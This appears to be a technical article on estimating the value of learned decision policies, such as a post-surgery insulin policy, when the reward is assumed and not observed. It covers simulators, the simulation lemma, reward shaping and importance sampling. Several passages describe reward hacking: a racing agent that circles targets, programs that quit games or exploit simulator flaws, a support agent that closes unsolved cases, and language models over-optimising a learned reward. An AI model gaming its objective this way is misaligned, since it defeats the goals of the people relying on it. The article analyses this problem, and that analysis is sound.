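# Validating a learned decision policy in simulation when its reward is assumed

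## What it means to test a decision policy without using it

A decision policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as the next dose of a drug or the next exercise for a pupil. Computer programs can learn policies from data, most often through reinforcement learning. These methods score each step with a number called the reward and search for the policy that collects the most of it. Because an untested policy can do harm, developers usually estimate its performance before anyone follows it, using records of past decisions or a simulator. The estimate also requires a reward. In many fields, including medicine, nobody has observed the outcome that matters, so developers have to assume a reward in its place.

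Insulin dosing after heart surgery is a typical case. Blood glucose often rises on the first day after the operation, and high readings are associated with infections, kidney injury and death, but too much insulin can make glucose dangerously low. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a policy called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 patients to recommend an insulin dose every hour. Suppose a hospital has this policy and a set of old patient records, and must decide whether to try the policy on patients. The records show what clinicians gave and what followed, but none of the patients in them was treated using the policy.

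### The parts of the problem

The *state* is the information available when a decision is made. For GLUCOSE, it consists of more than 70 measurements, refreshed hourly, including the last four hours of glucose readings and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The *action* is the number of units of insulin for the coming hour, capped at 10. A *policy* assigns an action to each state. The clinicians' practice, which produced the recorded doses, is the *behaviour policy*, and GLUCOSE, the policy being tested, is the *target policy*. Among the patients the team set aside for testing, GLUCOSE's dose matched the clinicians' dose 27.3% of the time. For the remaining hours, the records show what happened after a dose that GLUCOSE would not have given.

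The *reward* is a score for each hour, calculated with a formula that Desman's team wrote. The score is highest, at 0.2, when glucose is between 140 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Below 140 it falls in a straight line to −1 at 70, and above 180 it falls to −1 at 220. The formula also subtracts 0.001 times the square of the dose to discourage large doses.

Later rewards count for less. A reward t hours ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the *discount factor*. Desman and colleagues chose 0.67 because glucose changes quickly and a dose has little effect on readings many hours later. With that value, a reward six hours ahead counts for less than a tenth of what it would count for now. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards for one patient. If three successive hourly readings are 150, 200 and 100 mg/dL, the rewards are 0.2, −0.40 and −0.49, leaving aside the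 deduction for dose, and the return over those hours is 0.2 + 0.67 × (−0.40) + 0.67² × (−0.49), or about −0.29.

The *value* of a policy is its expected return:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and the expectation is an average over the courses of treatment that would arise if the policy π chose every action. The value therefore depends on the reward and on how patients are assumed to respond. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that the calculation would be easy if one could treat many patients with the policy and average the returns. The hospital cannot do that yet. *Off-policy evaluation* is the attempt to estimate the target policy's value from decisions that the behaviour policy made.

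### Three routes to an estimate

One method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the target policy would have chosen, and estimates the policy's return as the weighted average of the patients' returns.

Another approach is to learn a value function from the records. This function predicts the total future reward of taking each action in each state, assuming the target policy makes all later choices. The standard method is *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which Desman and colleagues used.

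The last route is to run the policy in a simulator, which produces the next state after each action, and average the returns over many simulated patients. Some simulators encode physiology, such as the UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used this model to test a learned insulin controller on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated children. Other simulators are statistical models fitted to the same records that the first two routes use.

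GLUCOSE had an FQE value of 0.0 on test patients from the database used to train it, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. On 649 patients from a separate multi-hospital database, the values were −0.63 and −1.02. The second comparison is more trustworthy because the team had trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on the first group of patients, judged by the lower end of its confidence interval. That selection partly explains the 0.0. For scale, a full day between 140 and 180 mg/dL without insulin would return about 0.6.

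Researchers often run several estimators, hoping that agreement among them will make the answer more secure. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates for each policy, including simulated runs, FQE and reweighting. The simulated runs use the same reward function as the training did. Such agreement can raise confidence in the arithmetic and in the predictions about patients, but it does not show whether the reward was the right one. Fitting the reward from data along with the patient model, as *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes for some simulators, does not help either, because the fitted version can only reproduce the rewards that somebody put into the data.

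### Where the reward comes from when nobody observed it

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) observes that healthcare seldom provides a single reward signal that arrives quickly and that everyone accepts. Death matters, but it is rare and comes late. Length of stay is easy to record, but a policy can shorten it by sending patients home too early. Developers instead use an *assumed reward*, which usually has one of four origins, though these overlap in practice.

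The most common assumed reward is a proxy, a quick measurement that replaces a delayed or missing outcome. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Park and Lee, 2024) studies heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Its reward depends only on a clotting test, not on whether patients clot or bleed. The reward is close to +1 when the test result is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. Under this formula, a result of 40 seconds (too little effect) scores the same as one of 200 seconds (far too much), although the first raises the risk of clots and the second the risk of bleeding. Reweighting the records gave the best learned policy an estimated return of 3.48, against −2.47 for clinicians. The learned policy also gave high doses more often than clinicians did, but the reward doesn't measure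 whether this would cause more bleeding. The paper lists its sole reliance on the clotting test as a limitation.

The author of a hand-written score, such as the glucose formula, also decides how good or bad each result is. In the worked example above, a reading of 100 mg/dL scored −0.49, worse than the −0.40 for a reading of 200, even though Desman and colleagues define appropriate control as 70 to 180 mg/dL. Before the deduction for insulin, a patient who stayed at 103 all day would have a return of about −1.3, as would a patient who stayed at 201. The clinicians' −1.29 could therefore come from patients whose glucose was too high or from patients whose glucose was within the study's own range for appropriate control. Glucose in the multi-hospital group averaged 134.5 mg/dL, so part of the clinicians' poor score there probably came from readings within that range.

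The formula can be defended on the grounds that guidelines for critically ill patients recommend 140 to 180 mg/dL and the designers wanted a policy that keeps well away from low glucose. But the designers chose the slope below 140 by judgement, and the policy reflects it. GLUCOSE and the clinicians disagreed most sharply near 140 mg/dL, where clinicians gave the test patients 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8.

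Developers can also infer a reward from what people do or prefer. Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, returned to heparin dosing with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They train a neural network to score the dosing in clinicians' records above the treatments that the current policy generates in a fitted patient model. The resulting reward can reflect considerations that no single laboratory test captures. But it also measures closeness to past practice, so it is poorly suited to evaluating a policy meant to improve on that practice. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that demonstrations do not in general determine a unique reward, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. They survey methods that instead fit a reward to people's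 comparisons of two behaviours. Comparisons are easier to give than good demonstrations, but a policy may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

Finally, experts can label outcomes directly. In the insulin study, two senior intensive-care doctors rated dosing plans for 20 patients on five-point scales for safety, effectiveness and acceptability, without knowing which doses came from the program. GLUCOSE's plans were rated as highly as those of experienced specialists, or higher. The ratings served as a separate check and were not used in the FQE estimate. Doctors can consider factors that a glucose formula omits, but these raters were predicting outcomes, since no patient had followed the program's plan.

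### Visible and hidden success

How much an assumed reward matters depends on whether people can see success when it occurs. If a bad reward keeps a robot from learning to place a cup on a shelf, anyone who looks at the shelf will notice. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known case from a racing game in which the reward was points for hitting targets along the track. The program learned to circle one spot where the targets kept reappearing. This earned it an excellent score, but anyone watching could see that it never finished the race.

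The doctor at the bedside has no such view, for two reasons. The first is that outcomes can be delayed. Gottesman and colleagues use the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in which death may follow days after the decisions that contributed to it, and a nearer goal such as steady blood pressure may be only loosely related to survival. Waiting solves this problem, at least where someone keeps track of the patient. The second reason is that each patient receives only one course of treatment. If a patient dies after a low dose, later records cannot show whether the same patient would have lived on a higher one. A randomised trial can compare the average results of two policies across groups of patients, but someone has to use the new policy, which is the step the hospital is hesitating over.

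Many tasks fall between the cup and the sepsis patient. Glucose can be measured every hour, but its effect on infection cannot. Phone programs that prompt people to exercise or take their medicine can measure the response to each message within the day, but, as Zhao notes, this doesn't show whether a better response leads to lasting health. The data in these cases look complete because every row has a reward, so it is easy to forget that someone chose what to count as the reward.

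### Two questions to keep apart

A simulator can predict outcomes badly even when the reward is close to what patients care about, as the sepsis work shows. Gottesman and colleagues gave +100 for survival and −100 for death at the end of the stay, with a discount factor of 0.95. About 21% of their patients died and a stay lasted 13 decision steps on average, so the physicians' practice had a value of roughly 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. A model fitted to the records put the learned policy near 70. With stays of the usual length, even a policy under which nobody died would reach only about 50. To reach 70, stays would also have to be about half as long, which is hard to believe of any sepsis treatment. Physiological simulators have a better record. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the UVA/Padova model in 2008 as a substitute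 for animal trials of automatic insulin control. Even so, *Diabetes Technology*, a review that describes a similar simulator, cautions that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and recommends simulation mainly for testing extreme situations and discarding designs that work badly.

A more accurate simulator cannot correct a score that values outcomes wrongly. Even if the hospital had a simulator that forecast every glucose reading without error, the formula would still rank a day at 200 mg/dL above a day at 100, because the fault lies in how the formula scores the readings.

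Errors in the simulator and errors in the score both affect the estimated value, but the hospital would need different evidence to find each. It could test the simulator by comparing forecast glucose with measured glucose. To test the score, it would have to find out whether patients with higher-scoring days went on to have fewer infections and deaths, and whether the dosing was the cause.

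## How errors in the reward and the simulator reach the estimate

The gap between a fixed policy's real and simulated values is the sum of two terms, one for error in the reward and one for error in the simulator's predictions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this result, known as the simulation lemma, to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. Its short derivation shows which kinds of evidence could reduce each term.

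### Splitting the gap in two

Let r be the real reward, meaning a score for each step that adds up to the real outcome, and let r̂ be the assumed reward. P gives the probability of each next state in reality, and P̂ gives it in the simulator. For every state s there is a forecast v̂(s), the total discounted reward that the policy π would go on to collect in simulation. The forecast equals the assumed reward for the current step plus the discounted forecast for the simulator's next state:

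$$\hat v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\,\hat v(s')\right]$$

Now suppose that the policy runs in reality and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, without end. The simulated value is the average of v̂(s₀), which can be rewritten as a chain of differences:

$$\hat v(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\hat v(s_t) - \gamma\,\hat v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

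Every forecast after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The next step is to replace v̂(s_t) with the right-hand side of the first equation and subtract the whole chain from the real return. At each time step, this leaves a difference between two rewards and a difference between two forecasts. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives

$$V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[r - \hat r\right] + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,\hat v(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\,\hat v(s')\right]$$

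Here d is the distribution of states and actions that occur when the policy runs in reality, with less weight on later steps. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the same decomposition in slightly different notation.

Both averages are taken over real visits, so a reward error counts in proportion to how often the policy meets the situation where it occurs, and contributes nothing if the policy never meets it. d cannot be estimated from simulated runs alone, because a faulty simulator may send the policy into situations it would not meet in reality.

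The simulator term also depends on the assumed reward, through v̂. A wrong prediction adds to this term only if v̂ differs between the predicted state and the actual one. In the heparin study, the reward depended only on a clotting test. A simulator that never predicted bleeding would therefore add nothing to the simulator term, as long as bleeding did not affect later test results. The harm from the missed bleeding would be counted entirely in the reward term, and a developer who checked the simulator only by its effect on the score would miss the error.

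Much of the theory leaves out the reward term. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states the lemma for two environments that share one reward, so only the simulator term remains. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) include both kinds of error, but their assumption of known rewards removes the reward term. That assumption suits a game whose rules define winning but fails wherever developers had to make up the reward.

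### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customers and scores it on the share of cases it closes, but customers care whether the agent solved the problem. The company has an old policy and a new one, and the figures below are invented. Each case receives a single score at the end, so discounting doesn't apply and the two terms are just differences between percentages.

| | Closed in simulation | Closed in reality | Solved in reality | Simulator term | Reward term |
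|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 70% | 70% | 65% | 0 | −5 |
| New policy | 85% | 80% | 55% | −5 | −25 |
| Change | +15 | +10 | −10 | −5 | −20 |

The simulator term is the real closing rate minus the simulated one. The reward term is the real share solved minus the real closing rate. The new policy raises the simulated closing rate by 15 points but lowers the real share solved by 10. Of this 25-point difference, 20 points come from the reward and 5 from the simulator.

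Even a perfect simulator would have predicted an improvement from 70% to 80%, and the company would have chosen the worse policy. The new agent closes many more cases in which the customer still has the problem, perhaps because it sends a link to a help page and marks the case as finished.

The two terms can also have opposite signs and cancel out. If the simulator had underestimated the share of cases the new policy would close, putting it at only 55%, the simulated score would have matched the real share solved, with a reward term of −25 and a simulator term of +25. A match between one simulated score and one real outcome is therefore weak evidence that either the reward or the simulator is sound.

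### How the errors grow with the horizon

Worst-case bounds show how large the terms can become. If the assumed reward is never wrong by more than ε_R, the reward term cannot exceed ε_R/(1−γ). For the simulator term, suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so that no forecast exceeds R_max/(1−γ). Suppose also that the simulator never puts more than a fraction ε_P of the probability on the wrong next states. This fraction is the *total variation distance* between the real and the simulated predictions. The misplaced probability can shift the forecast by at most ε_P·R_max/(1−γ) at each step, and adding up the steps gives

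$$\left|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the same bound with an extra factor of one half in the second term, because it measures simulator error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

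The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that contribute meaningfully to the estimate. It is 3 for GLUCOSE's discount factor of 0.67, 20 for the 0.95 in the sepsis study and 100 for a factor of 0.99. The reward bound grows in proportion to this horizon. The simulator bound grows with almost its square, because every step can add a prediction error and each error can affect the rewards at all later steps. The largest possible value, R_max/(1−γ), also grows in proportion to the horizon, so as a share of that maximum the reward bound stays constant while the simulator bound keeps rising.

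At long horizons, the simulator bound stops being informative. With γ = 0.99, ε_P = 0.05 and R_max = 1, it comes to 495, although no policy can have a value above 100. Lobel and Parr explain why. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace another 5% of the probability at every step without limit, and after 20 steps it has misplaced more than there is. They instead track how much the real and simulated predictions still agree, which after t steps is at least (1−ε_P)ᵗ. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

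$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P)}$$

In the same example, this bound is 83, which is still most of the possible range. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound can hold in general. Their proof uses a world with two states, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and a model that wrongly allows transitions from the first to the second. The reverse error, in which the model omits a real transition, could arise in medicine. Suppose a stable patient scores 1 each hour, a permanent complication scores 0, and the simulator omits a 1% hourly risk of the complication. With γ = 0.99, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is about 50.

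A smaller discount factor reduces both bounds, but it also removes later consequences from the score. With GLUCOSE's factor, a reward 24 hours ahead has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. If infections appear days after the operation, they don't have to be forecast because the estimate leaves them out, but the omission becomes a reward error.

If the simulated value of every policy is within some distance of its true value, the policy with the highest simulated value can be worse in true value than the best policy by up to twice that distance, because its own estimate may be too high and the best policy's too low. Lobel and Parr derive the same factor of two for a policy trained in a faulty model and then used in the real environment.

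The bounds are more useful for understanding how errors grow than for certifying a policy. Developers can estimate ε_P where records exist, but they cannot know ε_R without the real reward.

### Why more data does not help

The reward term does not depend on the number of records or simulated runs. In the support example, the new policy's closing rate of 85% would have a margin of about plus or minus 7 points with 100 simulated cases and 0.7 points with 10,000. The share of cases solved would still be 55%, because the extra runs only make the estimate of the closing rate more precise. More records of the same kind can reduce the simulator term if they cover the actions that the target policy takes, but the estimate then converges on the policy's value under the assumed reward.

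Other kinds of data can help. The company could call customers a week later, or run paired trials, in which the same case goes through both the simulator and reality. More labels can also improve a learned reward by reducing the random error that comes from having few labels, but they don't correct mistakes that all the labellers share.

### Reward errors that leave the ranking intact

A reward can give every policy the wrong value and still rank the policies correctly. If the reward for closing cases had overstated the value of both support policies by the same 5 points, the comparison between them would have been unaffected. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the exact condition for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. An added reward preserves the ranking of all policies, whatever the original reward was, if and only if every policy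 collects the same expected total from the added reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking.

A constant error in the reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if the process never ends, because adding c at every step raises every policy's value by c/(1−γ). But many processes end, and policies can affect when. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the same constant shift can then change which policy is best. A support agent that earns a small bonus for each message can gain by prolonging conversations. If each step carries a penalty, a policy can gain by ending early, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention programs that quit a game to avoid negative rewards. A hospital score that subtracted a little for each hour in intensive care would favour an early death over a long recovery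 unless it also penalised death heavily enough.

A broader class of harmless changes comes from *reward shaping*, in which developers add intermediate rewards to help a program learn. They first assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a measure of progress towards the goal. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When these terms add up over a run, the potentials cancel as the forecasts did in the derivation above, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run began and not on what the policy did. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that such shaping preserves the best policy and that any other added reward may change it, unless one knows more about the environment.

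Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the difference with a bicycle. The rider needs three moves along a road, each of which loses 1 point, and then a final move that earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point each time. With no discounting, a rider who does this forever collects more than one who reaches the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road solve the problem, because moving back now loses the 3 points that moving forward gained. The direct route earns 106 instead of 97, and every other route to the goal also gains 9. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who ran into the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal without penalising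 it for riding away, and found that it circled the starting point.

Even proper shaping changes the policies' values. From any starting state s, each policy's value falls by Φ(s), so two policies tested on the same patients remain comparable, but values from different groups of patients may not be. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that when a test stops after H steps, the return also contains γᴴΦ(s_H), and this can reverse a ranking if one policy tends to stop in states with high potential. For a stay of 13 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, as in the sepsis study, about half of the final potential would remain. Setting the potential to zero in every state where a run can end removes this term.

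In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) adds that the classical guarantee holds for a fixed potential, whereas many current methods change the added reward during training. In the classical setting, developers also evaluate against the original task reward, but they lack that standard when the reward is itself an assumption.

The glucose formula from the insulin study shows how to apply the condition. Suppose two policies start with the same patient at 200 mg/dL, and one settles the patient at 150 and the other at 100. The formula gives the second policy about 0.69 less reward for every hour at the new level. If both levels are equally good for the patient, this difference is a reward error, and no potential can produce it because its size depends on where the policy takes the patient. The deduction for insulin also depends on the policy's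 choices, but it is small. At the maximum dose of 10 units it is 0.1, about as much as the deduction for an extra 3 mg/dL above 180.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that errors in the reward for transitions that can never occur are also harmless. But most situations missing from a set of records can still occur. For example, clinicians may have kept every patient out of a dangerous state that a different policy could easily reach.

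### What happens when a policy is trained on the assumed reward

The ranking goes wrong when one policy spends more time than another in situations that the reward overrates. Training tends to produce such policies, because a search for the highest simulated value favours good policies, but also those whose value the reward or the simulator exaggerates. Kaufmann and colleagues cite examples of both kinds of exaggeration, including programs that exploited flaws in the simulation. The longer the search and the more policies it covers, the more chances it has to find policies with exaggerated values.

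Testing a policy with the same reward used to train it cannot expose a fault in that reward. GLUCOSE's training, the choice of the final model and the comparison with clinicians all used the same glucose formula. Testing on new patients guards against a policy that suits only the patients in the training data, but not against a fault in the formula, because the tests at every hospital use that formula too.

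The comparison with clinicians is also uneven. Clinicians lose points whenever they leave the target range because of something the reward formula omits, while the learned policy is trained to stay within it. The policy would probably score higher even if its patients did no better, so its higher score mainly shows that the training worked.

High accuracy on past records is weak evidence that an assumed reward will be accurate for a learned policy. Suppose the assumed reward is exactly right in 99 of every 100 recorded situations, where the real reward averages 0.6. In the remaining one, it is 1 although the real reward is 0. Its average error over the records is 0.01. A policy that learns to bring about that one situation every time would earn 1 per step in simulation and 0 in reality. Its reward error is 100 times the error on the records because it visits the situation 100 times as often.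 Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best available policy, is at least 0.6 per step. To rule this out, the average error on the records would have to be small compared with the frequency of the rarest situation that a policy could repeatedly bring about.

Learned rewards are especially vulnerable to simulator errors because their values are least reliable far from their training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, for which a learned reward could return almost any number. The paper includes this example because some methods of measuring the distance between reward functions depend on scoring such impossible movements.

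Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often over-optimisation occurs. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They trained policies on each proxy with increasing intensity and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. Policies that gave less weight to the future were less affected.

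The 19.3% depends on the mix of worlds and proxies that Karwowski and colleagues chose, and it includes drops of any size. A designer's proxy is also unlikely to resemble a random one. For these reasons, the figure is not an estimate for hospitals or customer service. But the programs had an exact model of each world, so simulator error could not have caused any of the losses, and the experiment isolates the effect of the reward.

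The explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and its value under any reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and each reward points in some direction within it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, the first improvements in the proxy also improve the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can improve the proxy only by moving along it, which may lower the true reward. The support agent, for example, might at first close more cases by solving more of them. Once it had solved all the cases it could, it could raise its score only by closing unsolved ones.

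This account suggests stopping training early. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a policy can avoid the decline if training stops once the proxy gains too little for each further change in behaviour. The threshold depends on the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their experiments the rule prevented the decline every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it stops training as soon as any plausible true reward might begin to fall.

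If the angle is larger than the developers believe, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the policy does as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy source, such as expert judgement. They also describe experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models against a learned reward while keeping a separate "gold standard" score. That score rose and then fell, but it fell less steeply when the learned reward came from a larger model or more training data. The extra data were labels from the gold standard, which a hospital with only a glucose formula does not have.

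## Estimating a policy's value from records of past decisions

The hospital with the insulin policy has records of thousands of stays but has not treated any patients with the policy. Every off-policy evaluation method uses each patient's states, the actions that clinicians took, and a reward for each step. When nobody observed the real reward, the analyst calculates the assumed reward and enters it in the data as if it had been observed. Any of these methods can therefore at best recover the policy's value under the assumed reward.

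### Reweighting the records

Suppose ten patients arrive in the same condition. Clinicians give such patients a high dose with probability 0.2 and a low dose otherwise, while the target policy always gives the high dose. Three of the ten receive the high dose, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

*Importance sampling* multiplies each reward by the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for a high dose and 0 for a low one, so the estimate is (5 + 5 + 0)/10 = 1. This is higher than the success rate of two in three because the sample contains, by chance, three high doses instead of the expected two. If the third patient had also done well, the estimate would have been 1.5, even though no reward can exceed 1.

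When treatment takes many steps, the ratios multiply:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad G_n = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat r_t$$

Here N is the number of patients, b is the behaviour policy, w_n is the weight of patient n and G_n is that patient's return. The assumed reward affects the estimate only through G_n. If it scores the outcome wrongly, the weights do not correct the resulting error in the estimate.

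Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples of patients would be the correct value under the assumed reward. This holds if the analyst knows b and b gives some probability to every action that the target policy might take. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, work with randomised tests, where the experimenter sets the probabilities and so knows them. Hospital records don't include these probabilities, as Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*. Analysts have to estimate how often clinicians choose each treatment, and the errors compound when the ratios are multiplied. A ratio that is 10% too high at each of 13 steps makes the weight about 3.5 times too large.

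The state must also include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a doctor gave a larger dose because a patient looked unwell, and nobody recorded that impression, the calculation wrongly attributes the poor outcomes of sicker patients to the dose. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain all such factors, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

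*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n G_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

For the ten patients, this gives 10/15, or 0.67, the average reward of the three who received the high dose. The estimate always falls within the range of the recorded returns, but it has some bias, which shrinks as the number of records grows.

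### How few records remain

Uneven weights mean that a large data set may contain very little usable evidence. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size* (ESS):

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If 40 patients have equal weights and everyone else has a weight of zero, the ESS is 40. If one patient among 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the ESS is 199²/10,099, or about 4.

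The ESS falls quickly as treatments get longer. A policy that recommends exactly one action in each state gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single disagreement during a stay removes the patient from the estimate. If clinicians choose the recommended action 70% of the time, independently at each of 13 steps, the whole sequence matches in 0.7¹³ of stays, or about 1%. With 50% agreement, it matches in one stay out of 8,192. At GLUCOSE's agreement rate of 27.3%, all 13 hours would match in about one stay out of 20 million.

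In real records, agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the others, so more records survive than this calculation predicts, but those records are unusual. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test group. On average, only 25 were treated as the learned policy recommended throughout, and these patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. Gottesman's team calls these counts effective sample sizes, but the effective sample size given by the formula above would be the same or smaller. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients in a stroke registry.

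Records also become less informative when policies choose at random among several actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a test problem about home visits to families. In two of its five states, the recorded policy takes one action 60% of the time and the target policy takes it 90% of the time. Each step in those states multiplies the average squared weight by 0.9²/0.6 + 0.1²/0.4, or 1.375. After 16 such steps the average squared weight is about 160, and 500 recorded families provide roughly as much information as three families observed under the target policy.

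A common remedy is to soften the target policy by giving a small probability to the actions it does not recommend. More patients then have a non-zero weight, but the estimate now describes the softened policy. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) does this by mixing in a little of the clinicians' estimated behaviour. It then selects policies that balance a high weighted estimate against a high ESS, and sets a minimum ESS. These ESS criteria protect against choosing a policy based on a few patients, but they also favour policies close to existing practice. Gottesman and colleagues consider that restriction sensible, since records cannot support claims about treatments that nobody tried.

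Analysts can also use *state-marginalised* weighting, which avoids multiplying ratios along the whole sequence. It takes the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching a given state at a given step, then multiplies it by the ratio for the current action alone. The variance of the estimate then grows with roughly the cube of the number of steps instead of exponentially. Estimating how often the target policy would reach each state is difficult, and usually requires grouping similar states together.

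In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) compared these approaches at LinkedIn, using a simulator that let them calculate each policy's true value. They trained 128 policies for timing phone notifications. Weighting by the whole sequence gave the least bias and the most variance, using only the current step's ratio gave the most bias and the least variance, and state-marginalised weighting fell in between. Only 38 of the 128 policies did better than the one that had produced the data, so a learned policy released without some estimate of its value would probably not have been an improvement. The reward was a visit to the site, which doesn't show whether users wanted the interruption.

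### Predicting future reward instead

FQE needs neither matching sequences nor the clinicians' probabilities. It learns a function Q̂(s, a), the prediction of future reward described earlier, for each state s and action a. The calculation starts with a function that is zero everywhere. In each round, the analyst computes a target for every recorded step,

$$y_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q_k(s_{t+1},a')$$

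and fits the next function, Q̂ₖ₊₁, to predict these targets from the recorded states and actions. The first round learns the immediate reward, the second adds the reward one step later, and so on. The final estimate averages the predictions over the patients' initial states:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_{0,n})\,\hat Q(s_{0,n},a)$$

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses every recorded step, including steps from stays in which clinicians departed from the policy. Each target combines the assumed reward with the function's estimate of the value of the action the policy would take next, and later rounds of fitting carry the reward back to earlier states. The method is weakest when clinicians rarely took that next action in similar states, because the estimate is then an extrapolation that the next round treats as data. FQE's result can therefore be stable but wrong, whereas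 poor coverage often makes importance sampling estimates vary widely.

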